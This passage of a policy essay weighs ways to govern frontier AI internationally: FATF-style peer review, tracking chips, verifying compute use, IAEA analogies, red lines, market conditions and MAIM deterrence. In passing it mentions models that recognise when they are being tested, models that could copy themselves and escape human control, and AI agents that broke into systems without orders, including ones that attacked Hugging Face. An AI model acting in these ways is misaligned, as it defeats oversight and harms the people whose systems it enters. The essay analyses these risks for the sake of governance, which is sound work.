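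2. **Peer review.** Officials from other countries read a government's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question regulators, police and banks. They grade the country on each recommendation, and separately on 11 outcomes that show whether the laws work in practice.
3. **Publication.** The members discuss the report, approve it and publish it. A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve.
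4. **Listing.** If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan of reforms with it. A much shorter "black list" names the worst cases, such as North Korea.
5. **Market consequences.** Banks elsewhere check payments from a listed country more carefully, charge more or stop dealing with it. Kida and Paetzold, in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (2021), estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of capital into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

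The United Arab Emirates went on the grey list in March 2022 and came off in February 2024, after it stepped up investigations and prosecutions. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to say how much the system has reduced it.

The table shows what each step might look like for frontier AI.

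| Step | Version for frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Standards for how governments supervise labs | Agreed tests and capability thresholds |
| Peer review | Foreign officials examine a regulator's powers, staff and past inspections | Regulators with a record to examine |
| Publication | A public report on the gaps | Agreement on what to keep secret |
| Listing | A list of countries with inadequate supervision | Willingness to list the United States or China |
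| Market consequences | Insurers, chip sellers and business customers demand more checks or leave | A reason for them to do so |

The last two steps are the hardest to copy. A bank that deals carelessly with a grey-listed country risks a fine from its own regulator, but a hospital that buys a good, cheap model from a badly supervised lab usually faces no such risk. A similar list of countries might therefore not change what the hospital buys.

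Listing also works best against countries that are too small to resist it. In 2016 the FATF found that the United States did not comply with its recommendation on identifying companies' real owners, but it never put the country on the grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The FATF can tolerate a few such exceptions because about 200 countries and territories follow its standards. Exempting the United States and China from an AI list would exempt nearly every frontier lab.

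The Financial Action Task Force's grey list also works too slowly for AI. The United Arab Emirates spent nearly two years on it, and a lab can train several new models in that time. Peer review is probably the part of the task force's system most worth copying. Britain, Japan and the EU could examine one another's supervision of labs without a treaty, and a bad report could embarrass a government even if no list or penalty followed.

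### Finding the chips

Certifiers and peer reviewers would depend on what national regulators told them, but rivals would want to check for themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

In a search for undeclared chips, new ones are easier to find than existing ones, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the special memory AI chips need, and that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these firms' plants could record each chip and follow it to a data centre.

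Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner would still have to find the building that holds it, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

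Satellites can help because chips get hot and need cooling equipment that is visible from above. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with a rough calculation of how much computing each could do. The calculation assumes that a chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of this.

| H100-class chips | Power | Seen from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
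|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of its size | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years |

A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. So a government that trained a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month would need a site large enough to attract attention, unless it tried to hide the site. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A secret site with 1,000 chips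 could break that ban in a month, in a building that looked like a supermarket.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices and shops but not from refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges or cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 chips uses no more electricity than a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. The inspector also needs the electricity company's help.

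These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The 10 MW figure comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. On the other hand, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. As AI methods improve, an equally dangerous model will need fewer chips, so smaller sites will start to matter.

### Finding out what the chips did

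Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is running, ideally without seeing the lab's secrets. Suppose a lab declares that it spent March training a model under the permitted limit. Chips with suitable security features could keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data the chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Alternatively, power meters could show roughly how much computing the site did in March, and a separate cluster that both sides trust could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared training run. If the repeated pieces match the originals and the declared work accounts for the electricity used, the site had little computing capacity left for a secret second run.

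Each method has a weakness. The United States might not trust logs from a Chinese chip, or China those from an American one, because the manufacturer could have hidden a flaw in it. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to partly avoid the trust problem by recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. The record would be evidence of what the cluster had been doing, but someone would still have to decide whether that activity was allowed.

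Some activities are harder to check than training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be hard to verify a claim about every use of a finished model, since inspectors would have to know of every copy. Research is also hard to control because an experiment may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that cheats would probably do forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster, then move to a large monitored one for the main training run. Inspectors would then have a chance to notice an undeclared method, if they could recognise it.

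People are the most readily available source of information. Employees can report violations, and inspectors can interview them and look for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a hidden violation and how loyal they are. Governments could pay informants, but Scher and colleagues note that this might look like paying people to betray their country. Inspectors could also visit data centres now. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such visits face no technical obstacle, but they take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between visits.

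In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that governments could verify rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, though nobody could do so today. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. The work may take less than five years, because the estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, such as that labs will learn to spread training across many small sites. But the five years begin only when the serious effort does, so verification may be further away than that. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years, since no army wants a rival to examine its drones' software.

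The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen therefore covers the subject where verification is least promising. The damage that Amodei feared in September could also come long before the verification tools are ready. A near-term agreement would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews, visits and intelligence.

### Counting plutonium and judging software

Politicians who want an AI agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Much of its work is accounting for nuclear material. If a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.6 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 0.4 kg is a measurement error or a theft. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly the amount someone needs for a first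 bomb, so it tries to ensure it would quickly detect a loss of that size.

Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but they would learn only how much computing a country could do. The same 10,000 chips can train a weather model one month and a model that writes malware the next. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. The agency also samples dust for particles from uranium enrichment, which a laboratory can identify, but training a model leaves nothing comparable. Any limit on computing will also have to fall as labs learn to train equally capable models with less of it, whereas 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now.

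An AI inspectorate would therefore have to judge software as well as count hardware, which brings back the problems of testing, including models that recognise when they are being tested. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers the nuclear agency's tools one at a time, which is more useful than asking whether the world needs "an IAEA for AI". The agency's bookkeeping and site visits transfer fairly well to AI, but its chemical analysis doesn't.

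Iraq showed the risk of relying on declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Afterwards, the agency began using information from national intelligence services, with strict rules on who could see it, and sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites.

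The analogy also has a political flaw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the agency reports violations to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have a veto. The United States and China have the most dangerous AI technology, but an agency modelled on the nuclear one would have its strongest inspection rights in the countries that have the least of it.

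### An agency and a list of prohibitions

According to Hindustan Times, the institution that leaders proposed in the Call for Control would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*) welcomed the leaders' appeal but thought the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. In June, OpenAI had asked for a similar organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted by Gizmodo.

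Calling governments together is the easiest of the three jobs to start. It needs a short list of thresholds, a duty on governments to report when a model crosses one, and somebody to call the meeting. But a government may not want to tell its rivals that one of its labs has reached a dangerous capability, and nobody could force it to. Verification would take much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and most of its present inspection rights date from the 1970s or later, so an AI agency could exist for many years before it could check much.

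The Global Call for AI Red Lines starts from prohibitions instead of an institution. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports more than 200 prominent supporters, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They will almost certainly not get the agreement they want by the end of 2026. The organisers left negotiators to decide what to prohibit, which was probably wise, since supporters who agree that there should be limits may disagree about every particular one.

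The clearest limits negotiators could set aren't always the most useful. A rule that no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is clear and important, and Biden and Xi said nearly that in 2024, but neither country can look inside the other's command system. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would be easier to check, but it would stop some harmless models and, as methods improved, miss some dangerous ones. A ban on models that can copy themselves and escape human control would address the danger directly, but two honest laboratories might disagree about whether a particular model could do so.

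The French Center for AI Safety (2025), one of the organisers, argues that separate national efforts won't be enough for a technology that crosses borders. Still, countries could adopt some red lines without waiting for everyone. The 1997 landmine treaty began without the United States, Russia or China, and it removed mines from the countries that joined. A similar agreement on AI would work somewhat less well, because a dangerous model from a country outside the agreement could harm people in the countries that joined.

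### Using the customers' market

Countries without frontier labs still have customers, which could give these countries influence over the labs. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others should jointly set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Labs would have to accept pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and prepare common prohibitions before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call for an international agency by the end of October, up from 22 at its launch, so there may be enough interest to try the proposal.

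If these countries provided 30% of a lab's revenue and the tests cost it 2%, the lab would gain by complying with a joint demand. If Brazil made the demand alone and provided only 1% of revenue, the lab would do better to leave. The countries therefore have to make the demand together and keep to it, although each would be tempted to offer easier terms in return for early access or a new data centre. Pooling the tests would also spare labs from repeating them in every country, much as the OECD system does for chemical companies.

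Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls this pursuit of leverage unrealistic and thinks safety advocates in these countries would do more good by helping AI deployment go well at home. The research institute Chatham House suggests that for many middle powers the most coherent strategy is to align deliberately with the United States or China. A country that depends on Washington for its models, and perhaps its defence, will hesitate to keep those models out. Trump has already objected to the EU's technology laws, and a larger group could expect similar objections.

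A market rule also applies too late for some of the worst risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale. A lab could use a powerful model internally for months, to do research or build its successor, before any foreign customer could demand an audit. The middle powers could reduce this problem by making sales depend on how a lab trains and guards its models as well as on the finished product, but their auditors would then need access to sites in the United States or China.

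Some middle powers also have leverage as suppliers. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three companies that make the special memory used in AI chips. The research organisation Forethought describes a deal in which such countries keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. To ensure that the United States kept its word, they might demand a way to destroy American data centres if it cut them off. It is hard to imagine any American president agreeing to that, but the suggestion responds to a real difficulty, which is that suppliers may lose their leverage once the buyer has a decisive lead and no longer needs their chips.

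### Restraint without agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes how rivals might restrain each other with hardly any shared rules. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If China saw that an American project was about to produce a model that could dominate China, it could sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. The United States could do the same to China. Because each would expect this, neither would try to build such a model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They think this situation may soon exist anyway, and want to keep it stable.

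MAIM has an advantage over the other designs because its penalty doesn't depend on a court, a vote or a customs officer. In a repeated game, a player that falls decisively behind can no longer retaliate, and sabotage would let it retaliate before that happens.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides and might be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead seemed close. But it argues that deterrence would only delay AI progress and would risk military escalation. If labs became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles. A government would then have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable. Deterrence also conflicts with the ordinary safety advice that labs should protect their models from criminals and spies, because the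 same protection keeps out saboteurs.

Governments would also struggle to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, which is a single event, whereas a model improves gradually inside a building. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting sooner risks bombing a data centre that was only doing ordinary work, such as running a chatbot. AI agents that break into systems without orders make misjudgements more likely, since a government might mistake an accidental break-in for the start of deliberate sabotage.

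Deterrence therefore needs some agreement, though less than a treaty does. Each side has to know which projects the other would find intolerable, and has to recognise a limited cyberattack as a response to such a project rather than the start of a war. To avoid such misunderstandings, the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed on notifications and limits on missile defences. Deterrence also doesn't address models that are too weak to give anyone dominance but capable enough to help a terrorist.

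### What needs Washington and Beijing

The designs differ a good deal in how much they need from the two main powers.

| Part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review of regulators | Not needed to start | Not needed to start |
| Market access tied to tests and audits | Not needed to start, but could retaliate | Not needed to start, but could retaliate |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Needed in practice | Needed for chips made in China |
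| Inspecting the largest data centres | Needed | Needed |
| A verified limit on training | Needed | Needed |
| Deterrence | Tacit understanding | Tacit understanding |

Chip tracking is the least obvious case. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have most of the important factories, but American companies design most of the chips. The United States has also long controlled what foreign factories sell on the grounds that they use American technology, so other countries could hardly run a tracking system if it objected. The system could start without China, but Chinese companies also design and make AI chips, and it would cover a smaller share of chips as they produced more.

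A limit on training needs both powers to agree, because neither is likely to accept one that binds only itself. Scher and colleagues' draft would let each verify the other's compliance both on its own and through a common body, and would allow short-notice inspections when one side suspected a secret site. This arrangement makes sense for rivals because neither would have to trust an international inspector it couldn't control. Both would still have to open some of their most valuable buildings to each other.

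Developing the tools doesn't require anyone's agreement. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo calls for governments to fund them so that the two countries can slow down together "without having to naively trust one another". Fortune reported that employees who signed an open letter in July also asked for tools built with international coordination. Either government could pay for prototypes and invite the other's engineers to attack them. Britain or Japan could also do this. If Harack and colleagues are right that development would take five years, a serious programme that began in 2027 would be ready in about 2032, but waiting for a treaty would delay the tools until five years after it.
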